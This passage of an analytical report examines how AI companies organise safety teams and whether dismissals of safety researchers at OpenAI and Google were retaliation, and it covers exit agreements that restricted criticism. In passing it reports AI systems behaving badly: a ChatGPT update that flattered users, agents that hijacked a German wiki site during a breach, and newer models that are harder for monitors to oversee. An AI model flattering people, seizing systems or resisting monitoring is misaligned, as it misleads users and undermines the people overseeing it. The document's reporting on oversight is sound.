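The companies' best argument is that most decisions that affect safety come long before anyone reviews a launch. The ChatGPT update that flattered users, for example, went wrong in training. A safety researcher on the training team could have questioned the use of users' ratings on the day a colleague proposed it, when changing it would have taken an afternoon. A separate team that sees only the finished model has to ask for an expensive delay, and if it does so often, colleagues will stop inviting it to meetings.

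People who build a product know where it is likely to fail and can fix problems themselves. TNW points out that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that many companies have moved security staff into engineering groups for this reason and been pleased with the result. On this view, an embedded safety researcher prevents many small mistakes before they become disputes, so critics who count only blocked launches underestimate the researcher's work.

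The argument for embedding depends on how many staff there are, though. Seven people spread over seven product teams can take part in more of those teams' decisions, but in none of the other teams'. A company that disperses a small group without hiring more people is therefore choosing close review of a few products over light review of many. The argument is weaker still in Microsoft's case, because its ethics and society team already worked closely with designers and did much of what embedding is supposed to do. Microsoft closed that team and kept an office that worked less closely with product teams.

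Critics mainly worry about independence. A researcher embedded in a product team usually reports to a manager who has a launch date to meet and may also decide the researcher's raise. If that manager rejects a warning, the researcher has to go over the manager's head alone. A separate team can send a memo signed by ten people, and its manager's success does not depend on the launch. It can also notice when five products share a fault that looks minor in each. The same number of people spread across product teams may miss this, because no one's job is to compare the products.

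Embedding safety researchers in product teams also makes little sense when they study products that don't exist. No product team in 2024 had a pressing need for the superalignment team's results. Moving the superalignment researchers into other research groups could keep their work going only if their new managers were willing to give it time and computing power.

Many of these disagreements are ultimately about who manages the embedded staff. A company can put a safety researcher in a product team and have a separate safety head set the researcher's pay and hear appeals, much as some companies place accountants in business units while the finance chief remains their boss. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for its preparedness work, in which specialists in different areas all report to Jain. But Jain's boss is responsible for research as well as safety, so if the two conflict, that executive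 has to weigh a delay against their own research goals.

### What happened after the changes

The departures of 2024 are the most frequently cited evidence, but they are hard to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI lost nearly half its staff working on long-term risks. He told Goldman that some of those who stayed after superalignment closed moved to teams where they could do similar work, so part of the agenda survived. He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about AGI risk, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was published. OpenAI replied that "rigorous debate" about risk was crucial. The closure can't have caused all the departures, because they had already begun when Kokotajlo quit in April, before the team closed. The board crisis and the shortage of computing power had already given people reasons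 to leave.

Meta's experience weakens the case for embedding safety staff in product groups. In November 2023 it moved most of its Responsible AI team into its generative AI group. By March 2024, executives in charge of generative AI had refused the parental controls that other staff were pushing for. Former Responsible AI members may have argued for the controls from inside the group, or may have been working on something unrelated, but their presence did not change the decision.

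OpenAI's experience in 2026 is more encouraging. Two months after Chen put safety under research, the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' test results, so safety staff could still influence a launch. But the Hugging Face breach had made OpenAI's leaders unusually cautious, and that autumn they might have listened to a safety team whichever part of the company it reported to.

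## Dismissals after an internal complaint

Closing a team also affects people who never complained, whereas a dismissal singles out one employee. If that employee had recently raised an objection, colleagues will wonder whether it was the reason. The company nearly always gives a different reason. OpenAI and Google have cited leaking, taking files, unsuitable conduct by a manager and sex discrimination, any of which could justify a dismissal if it happened and was serious enough.

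### Telling retaliation from discipline

Five kinds of evidence help to separate retaliation from ordinary discipline:

- how soon the dismissal followed the objection
- whether the company punished other people who did the same thing but had not objected
- whether its reasons stayed the same over time and for different audiences
- whether it followed its normal procedure
- whether managers cited the objection itself

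Timing is the easiest evidence to check when judging whether an objection led to a dismissal, and probably the least informative. Persistent critics object often, so almost any dismissal will come soon after an objection. A manager citing the objection as a reason for the dismissal is much stronger evidence, but few managers do so, especially when a lawyer is present.

How strongly a dismissal suggests retaliation depends heavily on how often the company dismisses other employees for the same conduct, which outsiders rarely know. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company normally dismisses 10% of the people who send a document outside without permission, while managers who wanted to get rid of a critic would dismiss that critic 80% of the time. An observer who initially saw a 20% chance of such a motive should raise that estimate to 67% on learning of the dismissal. If the company normally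 dismisses 70% of people for this, the estimate should rise only to 22%.

An employee can break a real rule and still suffer retaliation. Whether the dismissal was retaliation depends on how the company would have treated the same breach by someone who had not objected. If it would have given that person a warning, the objection explains the dismissal. The stated reason is then true but incomplete, so "pretext" isn't quite the right word. If the company would have dismissed anyone for the same breach, the objection made no difference, even if managers were glad to have grounds for dismissing a critic.

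A company can also apply its rules evenly to every breach it finds but look much harder for breaches by its critics. A lawyer who read a year of almost any employee's messages would find some breach.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's superalignment team in 2023. The company dismissed him in April 2024, and that June he gave his account in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

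By that account, he wrote an internal memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its key algorithms or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, who apparently pressed management about security. Within days, leaders let him know they were very unhappy he had gone to the board, and human resources gave him an official warning. He says the person who delivered it called worrying about Chinese espionage racist and the memo unconstructive.

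In spring 2024 a lawyer took him aside for a conversation that soon became adversarial. The lawyer asked about his views on AI progress, how much security advanced AI needed and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the board crisis. OpenAI then spoke to some of his colleagues and dismissed him. It had also searched his digital files, which he says is how it found the leak.

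The alleged leak was a document in which he had brainstormed the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. A link to internal slides remained, but outsiders couldn't open it. When he asked what was confidential, he says, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He replied that OpenAI had already announced a four-year horizon for its superalignment work. His reply is a good answer about the date but a weaker one about the rest of the line, from which outsiders could have learned that the company had no schedule for its preparations.

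He told Patel that OpenAI had explicitly named the security memo as a major reason for the dismissal. He recalled being told that the memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning," which he said referred to the warning he had received over it. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming, because he had not at first remembered who received the document, and objected to his discussing AI policy with outsiders.

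OpenAI denies the central claim. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation," according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star. The report presents the incident behind the memo as a breach in early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of its technology from an employee forum. But in a longer version of her reply, quoted by CryptoSlate, Bourgeois also said that OpenAI had dealt with the breach and told its board before Aschenbrenner joined. If so, he can't have written a memo at OpenAI a few weeks before the breach. According to a footnote to Patel's transcript, an item once linked there was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant, but the footnote does not identify the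 right one. OpenAI may therefore have been answering a claim about a different event.

### Whether the memo cost Aschenbrenner his job

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, his dismissal was retaliation even if the leak was a breach. OpenAI might call it ordinary discipline, in which a second offense is punished more severely than a first. But the first offense was telling directors, whose job is to oversee management, about a security weakness. An employer can reasonably want such complaints to go through managers first, and Aschenbrenner had shown the memo to leaders before he sent it to the board. The warning would be easier to defend if it was about offensive language in the memo. The memo is not public, but he admits that he was not at his most diplomatic.

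The lawyer's questions also count against OpenAI. Asking what Leopold Aschenbrenner did during the board crisis might help to trace a leak, but asking how much security AGI requires would not. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that he had been one of the few employees who did not sign the letter demanding Sam Altman's return. Leaders may have distrusted him for that as much as for the memo. They may also just have found him difficult. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a current OpenAI researcher who was alarmed by his readiness to annoy senior people, though another colleague praised his willingness to take on a neglected project.

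The timing supports his case less. OpenAI dismissed him several months after the warning, and it had promoted him only a few months before the dismissal. The promotion makes poor work an unlikely reason, but if it came after the warning, it also suggests that the memo had not ended his career there. Ilya Sutskever, who had supported the promotion, had lost most of his influence by the time of the dismissal.

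Aschenbrenner says that sharing safety ideas with outside researchers was "totally normal" at OpenAI, and that dozens of former colleagues were astonished by OpenAI's reasons for firing him. If he is right that this was normal, OpenAI punished him for something it tolerated in others. He did not name anyone who had shared a similar document and kept their job, though naming them might have got them into trouble.

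OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov at the same time for alleged leaking, according to The Information, which could not establish what either had leaked. Izmailov was a researcher on AI reasoning who had also spent time on the safety team, which makes him the obvious comparison. If he leaked similar material and had never complained about security, his dismissal would suggest that OpenAI was being strict about leaks that spring, but it would show very little if his leak was far more sensitive. There is no public evidence that Izmailov had raised an objection, so his dismissal can't be classed as retaliation, though retaliation can't be ruled out either.

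Aschenbrenner's claim is plausible and unusually specific, but its most important part relies on his memory of a conversation, and a named spokesperson has contradicted it. He turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because he didn't want to sign the agreement that came with it. This suggests he cared about being able to speak, which is some reason to take him seriously, though he could still be misremembering.

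### Timnit Gebru's disputed resignation

Google's dispute with Gebru began with a paper on the dangers of large language models, which she had written with Google colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell, and outside academics, such as the linguist Emily Bender. The paper drew together earlier research on the energy these models use and the biases they pick up from enormous collections of text. They sent it to a conference on October 7, 2020, after it had gone through Google's approval process, according to the timeline in *Towards best practices in public engagement by linguists* (Bender, 2022).

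In late November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, ordered Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper. She then offered to remove her name if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had made sure her team could cope.

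On the same day she wrote to an internal list for women in Google's AI lab, describing the order to retract and accusing the company of silencing marginalized people. She told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference," and suggested looking for ways to apply pressure from outside. The next night Kacholia rejected the offer and wrote, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She said this was because parts of the message to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

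Google has always maintained that Gebru resigned. Jeff Dean, then its head of research, told staff that she had threatened to leave unless Google met her conditions and that the company accepted her decision. But Gebru had offered to leave later, on a date still to be agreed, and Google ended her employment immediately, for its own reason, which makes her departure a removal. Vice reports that Bengio knew of no resignation and that California law treats such an immediate termination as a firing. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints Dean's message and Gebru's in full.

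Kacholia's message also shows that Google cited the e-mail in which Gebru made her complaint. It is less clear whether Google objected to the complaint itself or to how she made it. Dean said hundreds of people had received a message telling them to stop work on important diversity programs, and a company can expect a manager not to do that. But the same message contained her protest about the paper, and Kacholia did not specify in the quoted passages which parts were unacceptable. Google may have been sincere about its reason and still have punished her for complaining.

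Google's handling of the paper was irregular. Dean said Google required two weeks for review and had received the paper a day before the deadline. Gebru's colleagues replied in an open letter that, according to internal data, most approvals came just before the deadline and 41% came after it. The letter came from an activist group and wasn't neutral, but the figure is precise enough that Google could have corrected it if it was wrong. According to VOA Learning English's *Google Sought Greater Control over Research Writings*, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an additional review for research papers that year, so the normal procedure was changing. Even so, reading criticisms aloud to an author who isn't allowed to see them is hard to defend as scientific review. Google told Simonite that managers had been less open partly because they feared Gebru would spread the feedback around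 the company.

Dean also said the paper ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Authors usually answer such criticism by adding references. The conference later accepted the paper. In October, Dean had told Gebru that he would learn from reading the paper, so the leaders had not been hostile to the subject from the start. Some employees thought the trouble came from the paper's closeness to Google's search and advertising businesses, while others suspected rivalry with other ethics teams. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper or why.

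Gebru's case is only partly about a safety objection. The paper warned of harm, but it was written for other researchers, and her e-mails mostly concerned how Google reviewed research and treated women and Black employees. Retaliation for those complaints would be no less serious, but it would be weaker evidence of how Google responds to warnings about its products.

### Margaret Mitchell and the moved files

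Mitchell, who led the Ethical AI team with Gebru, protested Gebru's dismissal and began collecting evidence about it. She used an automated script to search her work account for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. In January 2021 Google suspended her, saying she had downloaded a large number of files and shared them with people outside the company. It dismissed her on February 19, after a five-week investigation. VentureBeat reported that Google said it had confirmed several violations, including "the exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees." Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

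Some of the files could fit both descriptions. Notes on how managers treated Gebru would almost certainly contain information about other employees, so an investigator could call them private data while Mitchell regarded them as evidence of discrimination. That doesn't explain the business-sensitive documents, which Google has not identified. If they included product plans unrelated to Gebru, Google's case would be strong, because an employee doesn't need those to document discrimination.

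Mitchell probably did break a rule, since Google made a specific finding and Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) cites a source who confirms that she used scripts and explains why. Google also gave the same broad reason in January and February, and it took weeks to investigate, whereas it had removed Gebru in a day. But shortly before the investigation, Mitchell had sent Google an e-mail condemning Gebru's dismissal as a terrible decision. The case can't be decided because it is unknown whether Google would have dismissed a researcher who copied the same files for a harmless reason, such as working from home.

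### What Google changed

Hours before it dismissed Mitchell, Google told staff that its inquiry into Gebru's departure was over but did not disclose the findings. Dean apologized that the company had not handled the situation "with more sensitivity," but he did not say that removing Gebru was wrong. Google said it would tie senior executives' pay partly to diversity goals, streamline the publication of research and involve human resources in sensitive departures. It would also more than double its employee retention staff, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

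Gebru replied that Google was adopting some of what she had "presumably got fired asking for" without holding anyone accountable, according to The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher*. Her reply is fair on diversity, because she had complained that executives had no incentive to hire women and Google then gave them an incentive to do so.

Google partly accommodated Gebru's complaint about diversity but tightened the control over research that had started the dispute. It said it would revise its review procedures by July and was trying out a questionnaire to assess projects for risk, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). The questionnaire could make reviews more predictable, but a Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial topics would now need more input from lawyers and product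 teams, the sort of people whose objections Gebru had wanted to see in writing. Another researcher, Nicholas Carlini, complained internally that after Gebru left, company lawyers had altered a different paper on language models, playing down the problems and removing references to Google's technology.

### Ryan Beiermeister and ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, a feature that became known as "adult mode." He answered critics by saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the feature inside the company. *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (Shopifreaks, 2026), a brief summary in an e-commerce newsletter,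 reports that she was concerned about users' well-being and child safety.

OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissal in February. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, the Journal reported that the company told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false." OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised, according to TechSpot.

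This case differs from the others because the alleged misconduct had nothing to do with her objection. Aschenbrenner's document and Mitchell's files were both connected with their complaints, so the two sides agree on at least some of the facts. Here they disagree about whether the misconduct happened. A company has to investigate a discrimination complaint even if the accused executive has just criticized a product. The criticism doesn't make the complaint false, but the complaint alone doesn't show whether OpenAI investigated it fairly. The details of the allegation are not public, and OpenAI would have a decent reason to withhold them, since they could expose the colleague who complained.

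In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely shelved adult mode, the feature she had warned about, after two delays and opposition from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding (Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026)). In early September the feature still had no launch date and the old restrictions remained in force (Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026)).

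The reversal suggests that her objection was reasonable, but not that OpenAI dismissed her for it. If other employees opposed the feature just as firmly and kept their jobs, that would be only weak evidence against retaliation, because a vice president in charge of product policy could obstruct a launch more effectively than most of them.

### How the tests come out

| | Timing | Others who did the same | Stated reasons | Procedure | Objection cited |
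|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | One day | Late approvals were common | Resignation in public, conduct in the message to her | Irregular review, immediate exit | Yes, the e-mail containing it |
| Mitchell | Weeks | Unknown | Consistent | Five-week investigation | No |
| Aschenbrenner | Months | He says sharing was normal | Leaking; he says also the memo | Investigation with questions about loyalty | Yes, by his account; OpenAI denies it |
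| Beiermeister | Up to three months | Unknown | Consistent | Unknown | No |

The evidence of retaliation is strongest for Gebru because it includes Google's own message, though much of her complaint was not about safety. Aschenbrenner's case is the most important for safety objections, and the written warning and whatever record OpenAI kept of the dismissal meeting could settle it. For Mitchell, it would help to have a list of the files she copied and Google's record of how it treated other people who copied similar ones.

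Neither Beiermeister's case nor Izmailov's can be decided on public evidence. The reasons given for Beiermeister's dismissal have been consistent, but a company can also repeat a false reason. An independent investigator could read the complaint against her, interview the people involved and report a conclusion without naming the colleague. The same method would suit the cases of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, which also depend on information the company considers confidential.

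## Dismissals over contact with outside safety researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner sent his document to outsiders on his own initiative, but Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had jobs that required them to talk to people outside the company. They were two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around October 1, 2026. The third, Jasmine Wang, says she lost her job over an executive's email.

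A company that invites in an outside evaluator has to decide who may receive information, on which subjects, and through which channels. An engineer who shows the evaluator records of a break-in may be doing what managers asked. But describing the next model's design to the same person in a private chat is probably a leak, even if the evaluator never repeats it.

### What the three worked on

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, describes their work. Korbak, who had worked at Anthropic, studied how well people can monitor a model's chain of thought. He had been investigating why this had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models. He was also the technical contact for METR when METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face breach.

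Balesni, a founding member of the AI testing group Apollo Research, also took part in the breach investigation. He was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI she helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Pressing one's employer to avoid certain model designs is an internal safety objection, though talking to METR is not in itself one. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the three researchers as fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

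### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI has consistently attributed the dismissals to policy violations. It first told the Journal that the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information," as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. On October 9 it wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

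OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. "Beyond" implies that OpenAI objected to some of that work too, so contact with the group was probably one of the reasons for the dismissals, even by the company's own account.

OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled, who received it or which policy each broke. *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of other outlets' reporting, reports that the company did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about the policies or about how it protects employees who raise concerns.

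Press reports describe the information differently. Bloomberg reported that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, while Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) refers to suspected leaks of model designs to an outside expert. In *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, Constantin (2026) writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, on the encrypted messaging app Signal.

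Redwood was one of the two organizations OpenAI had let in after the breach, but permission to discuss the breach did not extend to everything else. The three could have used disappearing messages to avoid leaving evidence of rule-breaking, or to limit what a stolen phone would reveal. Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI may have dismissed the three without being able to read much of what they had written.

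### What each researcher says

Korbak, whose job was to talk to METR, says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say which messages it meant or put anything in writing. In the open letter, he and colleagues add that the breach inquiry was unprecedented, that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time," and that he made every effort to follow them as they stood. If that is right, the policies on talking to METR can't have been very clear, though he could still have broken an older confidentiality rule that applied to everyone.

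Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking and replied that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. But he had shared materials after removing what he considered sensitive, and he says he checked in with his managers and board members and senior executives knew about the work. The dispute may therefore be about whether he removed enough from the documents he sent.

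Balesni's subject made this hard to judge. A commitment to build only models that people can monitor is partly about model design, which is among the things AI companies guard most closely. He could hardly have discussed it without giving outsiders some idea of which designs worried him.

Wang's account is different. She says an executive gave her access to an inbox for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access. IT did not, and the executive's messages kept arriving mixed in with her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again. On these facts, dismissal would be very harsh. Either OpenAI has other complaints against her, as its remark about repeated violations suggests, or it took the email far more seriously than she did. She also doesn't mention the Signal chats, which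 Constantin attributes to all three.

The researchers deny being the source of an article in The Information about designs in OpenAI's newest models that are harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their own attempt to agree on limits with other companies. This is a reasonable argument about motive, though people sometimes leak things that end up hurting their cause. The researchers had also heard rumors about a shared memo meant for the board, but they say OpenAI never raised it with them.

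### The open letter and OpenAI's memo

The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and posted it publicly on October 8. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier.

Most of the public evidence for this chilling effect comes from the three themselves, who are not neutral. But the effect doesn't depend on whether they were innocent, because a researcher who can't tell what they did wrong will probably avoid anything similar, including conversations OpenAI would want to happen.

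They asked OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. They also asked it not to go ahead with developments that make its most advanced models harder to monitor. Finally, they asked it to publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

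OpenAI apparently had the letter before it was public, because an unnamed research leader responded to its recommendations in a memo that the company says it shared with staff on October 7. The leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," according to NPR.

OpenAI agreed to the third request, to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, so its rules on the subject were presumably unclear. Yet two days later it announced that the three had violated "clear policies." OpenAI could answer that its confidentiality rules were clear and only its rules for evaluators needed work. That answer would fit Wang's case better than those of Korbak and Balesni, whose work fell under both sets of rules.

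It is too early to judge whether OpenAI meant its agreement. METR's October review of OpenAI's monitoring doesn't show what access METR has had since the dismissals, because it covered the July system. The early evidence on the second request is discouraging. Within six weeks of the letter, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

### Why OpenAI might be right

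A company has to control sensitive technical information even when the recipient means well. Rivals and foreign governments would pay a great deal for the design of a frontier model, and a leak cannot be undone. An honest researcher at a small nonprofit may still have a phone that is much easier to break into than OpenAI's network.

OpenAI faces a real security threat. In October it disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). It isn't clear whether the company knew about the device when it dismissed the researchers. Five people also told reporters that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. So OpenAI's employees had been asking for tighter security, which the company couldn't provide while letting each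 researcher decide what was safe to send.

A company cannot easily make exceptions for good causes, because most people who share confidential material think they have a good reason. If it accepted those reasons afterward, it would have no rule left to enforce. OpenAI's silence about the details is also partly defensible, since describing the leaked information could spread it further.

Some evidence also suggests that this wasn't a purge of critics. All three had posted in September about pacing or other safety concerns, but 394 OpenAI employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier," so leaders could have punished hundreds of others for that opinion. This doesn't rule out retaliation against the three who were most active in dealing with outsiders.

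### Why the company should not decide alone

If OpenAI alone decides what evaluators may hear, it can hide its failures from the people it invited to find them. Evaluators can't ask for a record they don't know exists, and often an employee has to tell them about it. Employees will be less willing to do that if they could be fired for a poorly chosen remark.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach shows how much control OpenAI already had over what outside evaluators could see. It gave METR and Redwood six days for their assessments, and critics complained that this was too little time and access. When members of Congress asked about the breach, OpenAI pointed them to those assessments, among other material, according to a follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. OpenAI had limited the evaluators' access and then offered their findings to Congress as independent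 research. The findings did expose the scale of the attack and the agents' misconduct, but in a September statement from his office, Casar still called the company's unwillingness to provide what members had requested "deeply concerning."

OpenAI also had a poor record of volunteering bad news. Nolan writes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site but disclosed this only after independent researchers revealed it.

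On October 29, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, the executives overrode the warning, and that decision was damaging. In late October, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. The older monitoring might have given some warning with only some of the later improvements.

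The lawmakers wrote that OpenAI's August 31 reply to Casar's earlier questions had not mentioned the two employees. This supports the researchers' side better than anything known about the Signal chats, because it concerns a failure that outsiders needed to hear about and that could have been disclosed without revealing any model design.

The House members asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep the pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers,"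 but their questions show they didn't yet know what the researchers had disclosed.

Secrecy is easier to justify for designs and infrastructure than for incidents and ignored warnings. OpenAI could let staff speak freely to approved evaluators about failures while requiring clearance to discuss technical designs. That would settle many cases, but probably not Balesni's, because a design that makes a model hard to monitor is both a trade secret and a safety problem.

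### The records that would decide

All three dismissals were removals. Whether any of them was retaliation depends on records that OpenAI mostly holds.

| Record | Would support OpenAI | Would support the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for working with evaluators, with dates | A rule already in force barred what they did | OpenAI wrote the rule afterward |
| OpenAI's investigation file | Specific secrets, shared more than once | Complaints mainly about how often they talked to outsiders |
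| Korbak's messages to METR | Disclosures unrelated to the breach | Answers to METR's questions about it |
| Balesni's shared materials and his messages to managers | Design details left in, or no approval | Details removed, with managers' approval |
| IT requests and the log of the executive's inbox | Repeated access and no request to remove it | One message opened after such a request |
| Earlier breaches by other staff | Dismissals for similar conduct | Warnings for similar conduct |

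METR could presumably supply its side of the correspondence with Korbak, and OpenAI could show an independent investigator most of the rest. The Signal chats may be impossible to recover. If they were deleted automatically, an investigator would have to rely on what Greenblatt and the three researchers remember, and on any copies OpenAI made when it checked the phones.

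## Exit contracts, whistleblower law and the freedom to object outside

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni published their open letter about a week after OpenAI dismissed them. Someone who left the company in early 2024 might have lost a lot of money by doing the same, because OpenAI at the time asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it and threatened to cancel their shares if they refused.

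A company has several ways to keep an objection from reaching outsiders, and they restrict different things:

- A confidentiality duty protects secret information, such as a model's design. Employees usually accept it when they join, and it continues after they leave.
- A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even criticism that reveals no secrets.
- A threat to vested equity, meaning shares an employee has already earned, is a penalty that pushes people to sign the other terms or obey them.
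- A rule on contacting regulators, such as a duty to ask the company first, keeps warnings from officials who could act on them.

Almost any technology company needs confidentiality, but a ban on criticism is harder to justify, since saying "I think OpenAI is reckless" reveals no secrets to a rival. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI's terms would have covered even criticism based on public facts.

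### OpenAI's exit agreement

Piper (2024) revealed OpenAI's exit agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, published in Vox on May 17, the day Jan Leike explained his resignation. The agreement barred former employees from ever criticizing OpenAI and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity.

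The threat rested on the governing agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), the company that handled employees' equity. A departing member had 60 days to sign a general release, a promise not to bring legal claims over past events. Otherwise the member's units (shares) would be "cancelled and reduced to zero." This clause does not mention criticism, but the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company." That gave OpenAI a lot of freedom over the release's terms, and it included a non-disparagement clause.

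The same agreement gave OpenAI two other kinds of leverage. It could cancel the units of a member it had removed for certain reasons, including a good-faith finding that the person's membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. Vox described this power as covering anyone OpenAI dismissed. The agreement's wording is narrower, though it might well have covered a damaging critic. Through one of its companies, OpenAI also controlled who could take part in tender offers, the organized sales that are often an employee's only chance to sell shares in a private company.

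Vox published more documents the following week. Two former employees had been given seven days to sign their exit papers, although the Aestas clause allowed 60. When one of them asked for another week, a representative refused. Another former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units but told him he would be excluded from future sales.

Non-disparagement clauses are common in severance deals, where the company pays departing employees not to criticize it. OpenAI instead offered people something they already owned in exchange for signing. It applied the terms to departing employees in general, so they weren't retaliation for any particular safety objection, but they most affected people who left because of one.

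### What refusal cost Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo had first raised his concern inside the company. He told the New York Times that in 2023 he urged Sam Altman to "pivot to safety" and spend more time and resources on AI's risks. Altman said he agreed, but by Kokotajlo's account nothing much changed. Altman seems to have agreed without committing the time and resources, although the only evidence is Kokotajlo's recollection.

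Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement, which put his equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts that equity at nearly $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing to sign preserved his right to give an opinion, but he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

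After Vox's first article, OpenAI said it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, and a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." If OpenAI kept its word, Kokotajlo did not lose his units, but he and everyone who signed had to decide without that assurance.

### Whether Altman knew

On May 18, 2024, Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision on canceling equity. He wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

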